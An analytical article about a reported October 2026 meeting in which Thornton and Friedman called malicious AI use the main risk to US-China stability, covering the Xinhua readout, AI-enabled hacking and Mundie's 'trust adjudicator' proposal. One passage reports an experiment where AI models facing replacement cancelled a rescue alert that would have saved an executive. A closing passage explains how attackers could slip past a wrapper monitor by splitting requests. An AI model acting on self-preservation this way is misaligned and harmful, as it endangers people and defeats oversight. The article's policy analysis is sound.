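# Thornton and Friedman on AI as the main risk to US-China strategic stability, October 2026

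## The meeting in Xiong'an and the record of it

On 23 October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met two Americans in Xiong'an, a new city that the Chinese government is building south of Beijing. They were John Thornton, co-chair of the board of trustees of the Asia Society, a New York institution that promotes ties between the United States and Asia, and Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist. According to the Chinese account, the visitors told Wang that stability is the core of the relationship the two countries are trying to build, and that the biggest risk to it is the malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI). Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when criminals use one to break into a bank's computers. It differs from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it.

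The remark, a single clause in a news agency's summary, implies that misused AI threatens relations between Washington and Beijing more than Taiwan, trade or the nuclear balance does, and that malicious people are a bigger worry than AI systems that escape human control. The two men also wanted the governments to act on the problem together, which assumes that rivals can cooperate. All of this depends on what they actually said, which is hard to establish.

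### The forum and the three men

Thornton and Friedman had come to China for the 2026 Global Governance Forum, which opened in Xiong'an that evening and ran until 25 October. Nearly 400 politicians, scholars, business people and journalists from more than 90 countries attended the opening, according to *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The forum was hosted by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which handles much of Beijing's unofficial contact with foreign politicians and scholars. It was the first forum of its kind, according to Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026), and came a year after President Xi Jinping proposed the Global Governance Initiative, a programme for reforming international institutions that stresses the equality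 of states and a larger voice for developing countries.

AI was prominent at the forum. Yicai's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）开幕* (2026) counted 22 seminars in five strands, and Hu (2026), in *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*, reported for the party-owned Global Times that the AI sessions drew especially strong attendance. Wang read out a letter from Xi and gave the keynote speech, calling for a system of AI governance based on general consensus. He also announced eight Chinese measures, which 齐 and 冯 (2026) listed for Xinhua's Chinese service in *王毅出席2026全球治理论坛（雄安）开幕式*. The first was to make a success of that year's leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, which China was about to host. The seventh was to publish a progress report on China's plan to help other countries build AI capacity. APEC and AI also came up in the conversation with the Americans, which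 was partly a host's courtesy to two prominent guests.

Thornton, a former president of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had already met Wang in Beijing in December 2022. *Wang Yi Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees of Asia Society* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) reports that Wang told him steady relations required the United States first to form a correct perception of China. The Asia Society, whose board Thornton co-chairs, also has a standing channel to the Chinese Communist Party. Asia Society (2024) described a closed-door discussion in New York in January 2024 with a delegation from the party's International Department, which it called part of a "track 1.5" dialogue, the diplomats' term for talks that include both officials and private citizens.

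Friedman has written on foreign affairs for the New York Times for decades and has won three Pulitzer Prizes. A month before he arrived in Xiong'an, the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación ran his column *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026), which urged Xi and President Donald Trump to cooperate on containing the risks of AI before a crisis forced them to act too late.

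Wang is a career diplomat who also sits on the Political Bureau of the party's Central Committee, so he ranks well above an ordinary foreign minister. He studied Japanese and served as ambassador to Japan from 2004 to 2007, according to the biographical note in Asia Society's *China*. He also spent about half a year as a visiting scholar at Georgetown University in 1997 and 1998.

Neither American spoke for the US government or could commit it to anything, so the meeting was not a negotiation. Xinhua identified both by their private positions. Thornton is a well-connected businessman, and Friedman is a journalist with a very large readership.

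### The Chinese readout

After such a meeting, a government or its news agency usually publishes a short summary, which diplomats call a readout. *王毅会见美国亚洲协会董事会共同主席桑顿、《纽约时报》专栏作家弗里德曼* (冯 and 苏, 2026) is the fullest readout of the Xiong'an meeting. Feng Xinran and Su Kaiyang of Xinhua wrote the eleven-sentence text in Chinese, and the agency posted it at 21:14 on the day of the meeting.

The first sentence gives the date, the place and the names. The next four report Wang's remarks. He thanks the visitors for their many years of work on behalf of China-US relations. He says the world is short of good governance in peace, development and security. He credits Xi with giving the world "an important public good" in the Global Governance Initiative. He hopes that the forum will gather support for reform and that his guests will contribute to its success.

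Three sentences then cover what Thornton and Friedman said, always jointly. In the first of them the two men congratulate Xi on his successful visit to the United States. That was the trip of the previous month, for which Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, had given 24 September as the date of the talks with Trump in Washington. The same sentence continues with the statement that the core of the "constructive strategic stability" relationship is stability. Then comes the clause on AI:

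实现稳定面临的最大风险是人工智能遭恶意利用

A word-for-word translation would be "the biggest risk facing the achievement of stability is AI suffering malicious use". The verb 遭 indicates that something bad happens to its subject, so AI here is the thing that somebody abuses. Shortening the clause to "AI is the biggest risk" would change the claim, because the Chinese wording doesn't cover an AI system that escapes its operators' control. It also doesn't cover an arms race in AI weapons, unless building such weapons counts as malicious in itself.

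The clause also does not specify who would misuse AI. Criminals and terrorists are the obvious candidates, and the two governments could most easily cooperate against them. But the wording would apply equally if one government used AI to attack the other's power grid, and the remedy could hardly be the same. The verb 实现, "to achieve", implies that the two countries have yet to reach stability, and that misuse of AI might stop them from reaching it.

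In the second of the three sentences, the Americans hope the two countries will cooperate more closely "on this issue" (在此问题上) and so provide the world with an important public good. In the third, they say the international community is watching the coming APEC meeting closely, and they expect China to use it to play a special and positive role on global problems.

The last three sentences give Wang's reply, which is essentially that both countries can and should develop AI well and keep it under human control. He speaks of guarding against risks in general and, as reported, neither accepts nor disputes the idea that misuse is the biggest one.

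Two details of wording bear on how closely the text follows what the Americans said. It uses 美中 ("US-China") when reporting Thornton and Friedman and 中美 ("China-US") when reporting Wang, so the writers took some care to distinguish the speakers. But the "important public good" that the Americans want the two countries to provide is, character for character, the phrase Wang had used a few lines earlier to praise Xi's initiative. Perhaps the Americans politely picked up Wang's phrase. It is at least as likely that the writers put what they had heard into the vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy, in which case they may have done the same in the clause about AI.

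### "Constructive strategic stability"

The relationship the two men were discussing has an official name, which was then five months old. Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 produced the idea of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (中美建设性战略稳定关系), as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) translates it. Sinica, a podcast on Chinese affairs, attributed the framework to Xi and asked whether it was a real doctrine of mutual restraint or a rhetorical tripwire, wording that anyone could later accuse the United States of violating. Wang briefed the press on the summit's results on its final day, and Sinocism's *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus* carries his remarks in both languages. "Strategic stability" is an older term. During the Cold War it meant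 that neither nuclear power could gain by striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to strike back, and that neither could gain by racing to build more. Governments now often use it more loosely, for a relationship without dangerous crises. The remark in Xiong'an makes better sense in the loose meaning. Hackers who used AI to cripple a bank could start a serious quarrel between the two countries without affecting whether either could gain from a first strike, although an attack on a nuclear command system might affect that too.

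### The English report

Xinhua published its English report, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), just after midnight, less than three hours after the Chinese text. Much of it is a straight translation, but it opens with Wang's remarks on AI, which come last in the Chinese, and it omits several things, including Thornton and Friedman's ranking of AI as the main risk to US-China strategic stability.

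| Point | 冯 and 苏 (Chinese) | Xinhua (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's thanks to the visitors | Present | Absent |
| Congratulations on Xi's US visit | Present | Present |
| Stability as the core of the relationship | Present | Absent |
| Malicious use of AI as the biggest risk | Present | Absent |
| The Americans' hope for cooperation | "On this issue", meaning malicious use | On AI in general |
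| The Americans' expectations of APEC | Present | Present |
| China and the US as first-tier AI countries | Present | Absent |
| Wang on human control and common rules | Present | Present |

In the row about cooperation, the Chinese text has the Americans asking for cooperation on "this issue", meaning the danger of malicious use. The English text omits the clause about malicious use, which left "this issue" with nothing to refer to. It says only that the two men are "hoping that the two countries will enhance cooperation on AI", which reads as an expression of goodwill rather than a warning and a request.

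Xinhua's other foreign-language services ran the same reduced version. The Spanish one, Xinhua's *Máximo diplomático chino pide esfuerzos conjuntos de China y EEUU* (2026), appeared about two hours after the English. The Russian one, Xinhua's *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026), followed about an hour later, and the French one, Xinhua's *Le plus haut diplomate chinois appelle à des efforts conjoints sino-américains* (2026), around midday. All three keep the congratulations, the general hope for cooperation on AI and the lines on APEC, but omit the clause. They match the English so closely, sentence by sentence, that all four probably derive from one edited text. If so, the omission was a single editorial decision, and its repetition across four languages is not further evidence that somebody wanted the clause suppressed.

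Xinhua has not said why its foreign version left out the Americans' warning. The warning may have been cut to shorten the text and keep the focus on Wang, rather than suppressed, since his thanks to his guests were cut too. Chinese editors made similar cuts for domestic readers. Half an hour after the readout appeared, a brief in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *王毅会见美国亚洲协会董事会共同主席桑顿、《纽约时报》专栏作家弗里德曼* (2026), credited Xinhua and kept Wang's words on AI but dropped everything the visitors had said.

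Ordinary trimming seems somewhat more likely than a deliberate omission, since Xinhua had already published the guests' interpretation in Chinese, where any embassy would read it within minutes. But an editor short of space would not ordinarily keep the congratulations and the courtesies about APEC and cut the only newsworthy thing the guests said. Beijing treats the formula as agreed between the two presidents, and may not have wanted private Americans interpreting it in front of a foreign audience.

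The foreign ministry's own text would be the natural check, but only part of it is available. The Chinese news outlet Caixin took Wang's opening remarks from the ministry's official social media account for its report *王毅会见桑顿、弗里德曼* (2026), which also disclosed that Thornton sits on the advisory council of Caixin's own summit. The remarks match Xinhua's character for character, so the ministry and Xinhua almost certainly issued the same text. If so, the ministry's version also included the clause about malicious use.

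No page about the meeting has turned up on the ministry's website in either language. The ministry does publish English readouts of such meetings, including Wang's talk with Thornton in 2022 and his meeting with the society's president (*Wang Yi Meets with President of the U.S. Asia Society Kyung-wha Kang*, 2025). Without one for Xiong'an, every English version of the key clause is an unofficial translation.

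### What the record can bear

The readout and the photograph Xinhua distributed are good enough evidence that the meeting took place. The readout is also good evidence about Beijing, since Chinese state media print a visitor's remarks on relations with Washington only when officials are content to see them published. Whatever Thornton and Friedman actually said, officials did not object to telling the Chinese public that two eminent Americans regard the misuse of AI as the main obstacle to stability.

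The Xinhua report is a much weaker record of the Americans' words. It gives neither the hour nor the length of the conversation, and its eleven sentences cannot cover much of it. If the visitors also raised Taiwan, or US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Xinhua left that out, no reader could tell. This matters for a word like "biggest", which a speaker may use after weighing the alternatives or just for emphasis. The report quotes neither man directly and attributes the same three sentences to both, although two people with such different careers are unlikely to have said the same thing. One of them may have made the point about AI while the other nodded or thought it overstated.

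When governments meet, each side normally publishes its own account, and the two can be compared. After two days of talks with Wang in August 2024, for example, the White House issued its *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024). Each side chooses what to include, but the points that appear in both accounts are fairly reliable. No American official took part in the Xiong'an meeting, so there is no American government account to compare.

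A participant's account could fill the gap. None has come to light from Friedman, Thornton, the Asia Society or anyone else in the room, though one may exist. Friedman did keep writing about the subject. On 18 November the Montevideo newspaper El País ran the column *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (Friedman, 2026). According to its summary, both countries will fully grasp the magnitude of AI in 2027. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions Wang. In the Global Times, Hu quoted several foreign guests of the forum on AI, but not Friedman or Thornton.

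There are still reasons to think the clause is roughly right. Friedman has one of the most prominent platforms in American journalism and would probably have used it to correct an invented opinion, but no correction has surfaced. The opinion also resembles what he had already published. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he argued that AI would force the two countries to compete fiercely and, with equal energy, to cooperate more deeply than ever before.

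Coverage of another guest at the forum helps a little with the more specific phrase, "malicious use". Chinese state television interviewed Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and CCTV News' *视频丨总台记者专访世界经济论坛创始人施瓦布* (2026) paraphrases him as calling for new global governance to meet the real risk of AI systems getting out of control. So Chinese state media did not attach the same stock phrase for AI risk to every foreign visitor that weekend. The report on Thornton and Friedman mentions misuse where the report on Schwab mentions loss of control, and the simplest explanation would be that the guests had talked about different things. This is thin evidence, because the Schwab report comes from a different outlet and a different kind of conversation.

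The ranking of AI above other dangers probably came from Friedman, and the emphasis on misuse may well have too. The readout is the only evidence that Thornton agreed with either point.

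## The case that Friedman and Thornton make

The clause about malicious use closely matches Friedman's own words in English. In early May 2026, a week before Trump flew to Beijing, Friedman urged the two countries to create "guardrails against the malign uses of A.I." "Guardrails" is diplomats' loose word for agreed limits on how people build or use AI, and "malign uses" is about the closest English equivalent of 恶意利用, the term in the Xinhua readout. Because the Chinese term is common, the match doesn't prove that the emphasis on misuse came from Friedman rather than from an editor in Beijing, but it does make that more likely.

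The phrase comes from Friedman's column *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026), which gives the fullest version of the argument behind the remark. Much of the reasoning comes from Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, whom Friedman calls his tutor and partner on the subject.

Thornton's part in the argument is much less clear. No speech or article by him on AI and China has surfaced, from the forum or from earlier. He used to chair the board of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute that named its China centre after him and began unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security in 2019. He has probably heard the case for cooperation many times, but it is unclear whether he accepts Friedman's reasons for it. As a former investment banker, he might want calm between the two countries for reasons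 that have little to do with hackers. The argument that follows is therefore Friedman and Mundie's.

### The steps of the argument

Mundie starts with spying, telling Friedman that the United States and China have for years probed each other's networks, stolen information and left malicious software behind. Neither has turned off the other's electricity, because each knows that the other could do the same in return. In his view, the two governments had created a cyber version of mutually assured destruction, the form of nuclear deterrence in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

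In Friedman's account, agentic AI lets other people into this standoff. An agentic system uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, instead of only answering questions. One such task is breaking into a power company, which involves mapping the company's network, finding a flaw in its software, writing code to exploit it, and moving from the office computers to the machines that control the current. Governments employ teams of specialists to do this. If an AI system can do most of it, an attacker needs little money and hardly any expertise. His example is two men in a cave with a laptop, a satellite internet link and access to the latest models.

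He had in mind Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 technology companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, quoted the company's statement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, soon restricted a model of its own for similar reasons.

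Retaliation does little to deter two men in a cave, because deterrence needs an attacker whom the victim can identify and who owns something worth destroying. The two men have no power grid, banks or fixed address. But the New York Times column lists terrorists, anarchists, criminals, political groups and small nation-states as possible attackers, and some are easier to deter than others. A small state has territory and a government, so a large one can threaten it with retaliation. Criminals mostly want to be paid and to stay out of prison. When the ransomware gang DarkSide caused the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States in May 2021, it said within days that it only wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society. Shortly afterwards it said it was closing down. The argument is strongest for attackers who want the damage for its own sake, a smaller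 group than Friedman's list suggests.

Both economies are vulnerable to such people, partly because they run on much the same software. Most of China's home-grown operating systems build on Linux, which is also everywhere in American data centres. Owning the best AI doesn't remove the problem. Some Americans had welcomed Mythos as a way to stay ahead of China, and a commentary on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz warned Americans not to "confuse being first with being safe", because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw while a defender has to find and repair them all. China may have an extra weakness. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, the big Chinese platforms leave an unusually large opening for attackers because their designers had to meet the government's demands for surveillance.

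The last premise is that American and Chinese companies build the leading systems. Friedman names four American firms (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance), and wants both governments to work with all seven. If Washington persuaded the American firms to hold back their most dangerous models, one Chinese firm that released an equally capable model would undo the effort. An American release would likewise undo restraint by the Chinese firms. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, anticipated this problem in *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (Reif, 2026), writing three weeks after the Mythos announcement that similar breakthroughs would surely soon follow from China as well as from Anthropic's American competitors.

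Friedman and Thornton argue that AI threatens both the United States and China, and that neither government can contain the threat alone. Their argument is valid, but with two important qualifications.

Friedman's scenario of the two men in the cave requires either that the companies' safeguards fail or that someone publishes or steals a model about as capable as the restricted ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what its customers do with it and cut them off. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Friedman and Mundie assume that one of these conditions will eventually be met. If that takes several years longer than they expect, defenders might repair a good deal of software first.

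The other is that the word "alone" fits defence less well than it fits the spread of the models. A single government can't stop the spread, but each government can order its own power companies and banks to repair their systems without asking the other. A country that did this thoroughly would still have a reason to cooperate, but a weaker one.

### Volt Typhoon and mutual deterrence

Friedman's only evidence for the claim that the two states already deter one another is Mundie's word. The best public test of this claim is the case of Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state.

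Microsoft disclosed the group in May 2023, after finding it in the networks of infrastructure operators in the United States and on Guam, the Pacific island that hosts large American bases. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The choice of targets didn't look like ordinary espionage to the agencies, and they concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy American infrastructure in a major crisis or a war.

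China denies this. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that US agencies had invented the connection with Beijing. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission.

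Friedman never names Volt Typhoon, although his sentence about the malware that each country has planted in the other's systems covers it. Some of the record fits Mundie's account well. China seems to have acquired the ability to cut off at least some of America's electricity, and nobody has publicly tied a blackout to it.

But peacetime would look the same without any deterrence in cyberspace, because a government that plans to disable its rival's ports and power stations at the start of a war has no reason to do it earlier. Beijing could also be holding back because it sells a great deal to the United States, or because Washington could answer a blackout with sanctions or missiles, rather than because it fears for its own power stations. In a 2017 article on deterrence in cyberspace, the political scientist Joseph Nye listed four things that can restrain an attacker: the threat of punishment,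 good defences, economic ties that make an attack hurt the attacker too, and norms. Mundie's comparison covers only the threat of punishment in kind.

Much less is public about what the United States could do to China. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, and warned that the damage could have reached communications, finance and the power supply. The US government has never published what access it has to the Chinese grid, though it probably has some. But mutually assured destruction works because each side is sure of what the other can do, and outsiders have little more than accusations about what the United States can do.

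A deeper flaw in the nuclear comparison is that a foothold in a computer network may not last. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, so that neither side gains by striking first. A foothold can be lost to a software update, or deleted by an owner who discovers it. In January 2024, the US Justice Department said the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon was using to hide its traffic. A government with such footholds has a reason to use them early in a crisis, before the other side finds them. It also can't reveal them as a warning, because that would tell the victim where to look. This is close to the opposite of strategic stability in the Cold War sense. AI could make the problem worse by helping defenders find intruders faster, which would shorten the life of every foothold.

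Specialists have long made this sort of objection. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 study for the RAND Corporation, Martin Libicki asked whether a country that wanted to deter cyberattacks could know who had attacked it, put the attacker's assets at risk, and do so repeatedly. The answers are mostly yes for nuclear weapons, but all three are doubtful for cyberattacks.

Friedman can make his argument without the strong claim. He needs only to show that governments are more careful than terrorists because they have territory, trade and armed forces to lose. That is plausible, and nothing about Volt Typhoon contradicts it. But he can no longer say that newcomers are about to upset a settled balance. If the American account of Volt Typhoon is right, China has spent years preparing to attack American infrastructure, and Friedman wants both governments to help prevent such attacks. If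 a Chinese or American agency used AI to prepare them better, that would also be a malicious use of AI, at least in the eyes of the victim.

### From a common enemy to an unstable relationship

Friedman's published argument also differs from the statement in the readout. He concludes that the United States and China share an enemy. A shared enemy normally draws countries together, which is why he compares the moment with Nixon's visit to Mao. But according to Xinhua, the two Americans said that misuse of AI was the biggest risk to stability between the two countries. That claim needs an explanation of why a common danger would set them against each other.

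The most likely explanation is that one government would wrongly blame the other for an attack. If the power failed in several American cities during a confrontation over Taiwan and investigators found signs of a break-in, Washington would suspect Beijing immediately, because it already believes that Chinese hackers have spent years in such networks. Any evidence that cleared Beijing could take weeks to collect, and a Chinese denial would sound just like the denials about Volt Typhoon. The Volt Typhoon case therefore weakens Mundie's claim about deterrence but gives some support to the Xiong'an remark. A small group's attack becomes easier to mistake for an act of war as the two governments plant more footholds in each other's networks.

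Something similar happened on a small scale in February 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and officials feared that Baghdad was responsible. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

The two countries could also quarrel even if both knew who had carried out an attack. If criminals emptied Chinese banks with the help of an American model, or shut down American hospitals with a Chinese model that anyone could download, the victims' government would blame the government that had allowed the model's release.

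Friedman's columns come close to these points without quite making them. If Xinhua's report is accurate, he and Thornton went further in Xiong'an. In September 2025 Friedman predicted that thieves, hackers and terrorists with AI would destabilise both countries long before the two went to war with each other. He meant disorder inside each country, not a crisis between them. In April 2026 he wrote that the new hacking tools might well come to endanger the United States and China more than either endangers the other. That compares dangers to each country, not dangers to the relationship. In May he called AI the "most important and immediate" of a set of planetary problems that also included climate change, pandemics, migration, supply chains and the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, but not Taiwan or tariffs.

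### How the argument changed

Cyberattacks were a late addition to Friedman's thinking about China. In December 2024, after an earlier trip, Friedman (2024) wrote in *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China* that the United States and China were like two elephants looking at each other through a straw. He thought they suddenly had much more to discuss than trade, Taiwan and which was stronger.

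By September 2025 Friedman had a specific, mostly commercial reason for the United States and China to cooperate. He expected AI to be in watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers soon, all of them connected and collecting data. He asked readers to imagine that the world's best artificial hip was Chinese and constantly learned about its owner's body. He wrote that he wouldn't have it put in unless the two countries had agreed to build a common ethical standard into every such device. He thought every product would raise the same problem as TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Trump accused in 2020 of capturing vast amounts of data about Americans. In March 2025 he had described to Chinese economists in Beijing a nightmare set in 2030, in which America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce.

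In the same 2025 column, Friedman gave at least as much room to loss of control, the worry that machines might act on their own, as to misuse. Mundie told him that people were creating a "new species". Friedman called AI the first "quadruple-use" technology. He wrote that a person can use a hammer to build a neighbour's house or to smash it, but a robot might decide for itself to do either. He cited an experiment in which researchers told AI models that an executive was about to replace them, then gave them the chance to cancel a rescue alert that would have saved the executive's life. More than half of the models cancelled it.

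Friedman's earlier argument already included malicious people, though. He compared AI to a "nuclear bazooka" in everyone's hands and wrote that no doctrine of mutually assured destruction applied to it, because private companies build it and anyone can get it from them. This seems to contradict what Mundie told him eight months later, that the two governments were recreating mutual destruction in cyberspace. The two statements are compatible if deterrence restrains governments but fails once everybody is armed, and that contrast became central to the May argument.

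Mythos changed which dangers Friedman put first. In the April column he imagined a child coming home from school and mentioning having taken down the power grid with some friends. His argument no longer depended on AI reaching toasters and hips, because the flaws were in software that hospitals, airlines and waterworks already ran. He still mentioned autonomous AI systems as possible attackers alongside humans. By May the hips, soybeans and disobedient robots no longer appeared, though there was one more reference to a new species. Mundie was now asking the two countries to come together "if only on this narrow issue".

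The narrower request is more realistic than the 2025 version, which depended on a "trust adjudicator", Mundie's proposed layer inside every AI system that would check each action against law and shared ethics before the system carried it out. An agreement to keep hacking tools away from terrorists doesn't require deep shared ethics, because both countries already outlaw the crime.

Judging by their headlines and summaries, the later columns continued in the same direction. On 23 September 2026, the eve of Trump's talks with Xi in Washington, La Nación ran a Friedman column under a headline that translates as "Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry between the US and China". That is closer to the Xiong'an ranking than anything in the May column, although the newspaper may have written the headline itself. The column opens with Trump's prediction from February 2020, quoted without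 naming anyone, that the coronavirus would miraculously go away by April, once the weather got warmer. Friedman was presumably warning the president not to wait again, this time on AI.

El País filed Friedman's November column under cybersecurity, so the new emphasis seems to have lasted. The summary also describes AI as an astonishing opportunity for humanity and an unprecedented threat.

### The reliance on Craig Mundie

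Friedman wrote in 2025 that he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking and regarded him as a partner in forming the thesis. The Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), a shortened reprint of the May column, shows how much Mundie contributed because it stops just before he first appears. It includes the two men in the cave and the warning that time had run out, but leaves out the explanation of why governments hold back and small groups would not.

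Critics see this dependence as a serious weakness. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the claims in the 2025 columns lacked scientific evidence, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. She focused on the stories of AI teaching itself new languages and of chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, both of which she thinks training data can explain. She is right about languages, and Friedman partly conceded the point when he reported that the training data had included text in several languages. Her explanation of hidden agendas would show where the behaviour came from, but not that it is harmless. The argument of May 2026 barely uses the "new species" idea that she criticises, and AI can be dangerous in a terrorist's hands without having any agenda.

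flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a polemical blog post about the April column, goes after Mundie himself. It recounts the bankruptcy of his computer company in 1992 and a string of failed Microsoft products, including WebTV and the Pocket PC. This has little to do with whether Mundie understands attacks on infrastructure. The post also records, as evidence of mere connections, that he sat on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee under three presidents, and that is considerably more relevant. It is wrong, too, that Friedman cited no other technical source. He quoted Anthropic's statement and referred to technologists who were involved in private talks with the Trump administration.

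However, neither Anthropic nor the technologists count as a second opinion, because Anthropic had a product to promote and the technologists are anonymous. A better point in the blog is that someone who calls an adviser his tutor is badly placed to notice when the tutor is wrong. The blog also notes that Americans already feared teenagers with modems in 1983, when the film *WarGames* came out, so the child who takes down the power grid has been a stock figure for over forty years.

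Others have independently reached much of the same conclusion. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, warned of the danger in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (Walden, 2026). The writer Robert Wright argued in his NonZero Newsletter that both countries could lose at once, as in a pandemic, and that self-interest should therefore lead them to cooperate. He noted that the calls for cooperation over Mythos had come mainly from "old timers" such as Friedman, The Economist and himself. Gina Raimondo's agreement is the most telling, because as commerce secretary she tightened the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) argued that the United States should outcompete China on the technology while working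 with it on the risks.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because in the spring of 2026 most of these people were reacting to one announcement by one company. Two months later, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked the episode in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointing out that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had leapt, and that the company was now selling the supposedly dangerous model with some guardrails added. His evidence is thin too. Two quiet months prove little about a tool that few people had, and the added guardrails may have made the sale acceptable. But he is right that outsiders need to check a company's warnings about its own product.

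The objection about Mundie is therefore stronger against some steps of the argument than others. Former officials and other commentators also say that the hacking tools are dangerous, that both economies are vulnerable and that the two countries need to work together. But Friedman relies on Mundie alone for mutual deterrence in cyberspace, which is the step that the public record supports least, as a specialist in cyber conflict could have told him.

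Mundie, who takes part in a dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts, was also an important source for Friedman's view of China. In 2025 he told Friedman that the Chinese often seemed far more worried about the technology's downsides than many people in American industry and government. But Chinese experts who join such dialogues may well worry more than the officials and companies that decide what China builds.

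## Friedman and Mundie's plan for shared control of AI

In March 2025 Friedman urged Washington and Beijing to equip AI systems with moral reasoning and "embedded usage controls", in a column that also ran in the Oman Observer as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025). He didn't explain there how the controls would work, but he presented Mundie's design for them in his September 2025 column.

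The design has three principles. The first is that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow. The second is that every AI system must contain a trust adjudicator to check its actions. The third is that the two governments should negotiate the details through three working groups, much as Washington and Moscow once did over nuclear weapons. The technical group would work out how to apply the check across different models and platforms, and the legal group would draft the necessary laws. The diplomatic group would bring in other countries and find protection against those that refused to join. Friedman mentions no exemption for armies or spies.

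The point about speed is fair. Banks already let software block suspicious card payments because no clerk could review them in time. Melanie Mitchell, the cognitive scientist who accused Friedman of "magical thinking", wants human-led regulation instead, according to The Decoder. Her position is closer to Mundie's than it sounds, because people still write the rules in his design. The plan is weaker on how to handle the adjudicator's mistakes. Friedman describes no way to appeal its decisions and no person who could overrule it.

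### The trust adjudicator

The check begins when a person or the AI system proposes an action, such as moving money or running code. The adjudicator compares the action with the written law of the country where the system is operating. Nearly every country outlaws theft, fraud and murder, so many harmful actions should fail at this point. If no law covers the action, the adjudicator uses what Friedman calls doxa, a term from Greek philosophy for a community's shared beliefs, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life. It then allows or blocks the action.

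In *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, MacFie quotes Mundie's more detailed description. The adjudicator is a wrapper, a separate program around an existing AI model. It receives the model's inputs and proposed outputs, and signs the outputs it permits. The rules come from something like "a giant curated wiki", in which each country fills in its own page without negotiating with anyone. A system operating in India would apply the Indian page.

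Mundie had favoured separate national rules before. According to The Washington Times (2024), he, Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt wrote in their book *Genesis* that no single culture should expect to dictate the morality of another's machines. The shared beliefs are less clearly defined. In *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, from June 2025, Mundie (2025) listed three standards: written law, natural law (moral principles that hold everywhere, whatever governments enact) and doxa, which the interview's summary defines as cultural norms. Friedman's column omits natural law and describes doxa as universal. But cultural norms differ between countries, and the adjudicator would need them most where no written law gives an answer.

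Suppose that somebody in Ohio asks an AI agent to list every device on a power company's network, find those with unrepaired flaws, and write code to prove that each flaw is real. The request could come from the company's own security engineer or from someone planning a blackout. The adjudicator consults the American page. US law lets people enter a computer only with authorisation, so the adjudicator can't tell from the request alone whether it is legal. Shared moral beliefs don't come into it, because a law applies, and they wouldn't help anyway, because they also depend on whether the person has permission.

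The adjudicator now has to guess. Blocking the request would deny the power company a quick way to find its weak points before an attacker does, but allowing the request may help the attacker.

A system of permissions would remove much of the guesswork. Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT and Stanford, says trust in AI agents depends on identity, permission and predictability, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Designing Trust into the Age of AI Agents* (2026). The power company could give its engineer a signed authorisation, and the adjudicator could refuse to scan the network without one. That would stop a careless attacker, but a more skilled one would steal the engineer's credentials or split the job into requests that look harmless one at a time. The attacker might ask for a program to list the devices on a home network, then an explanation of an error message, then a correction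 to some code, and a wrapper that judged each output separately would sign them all.

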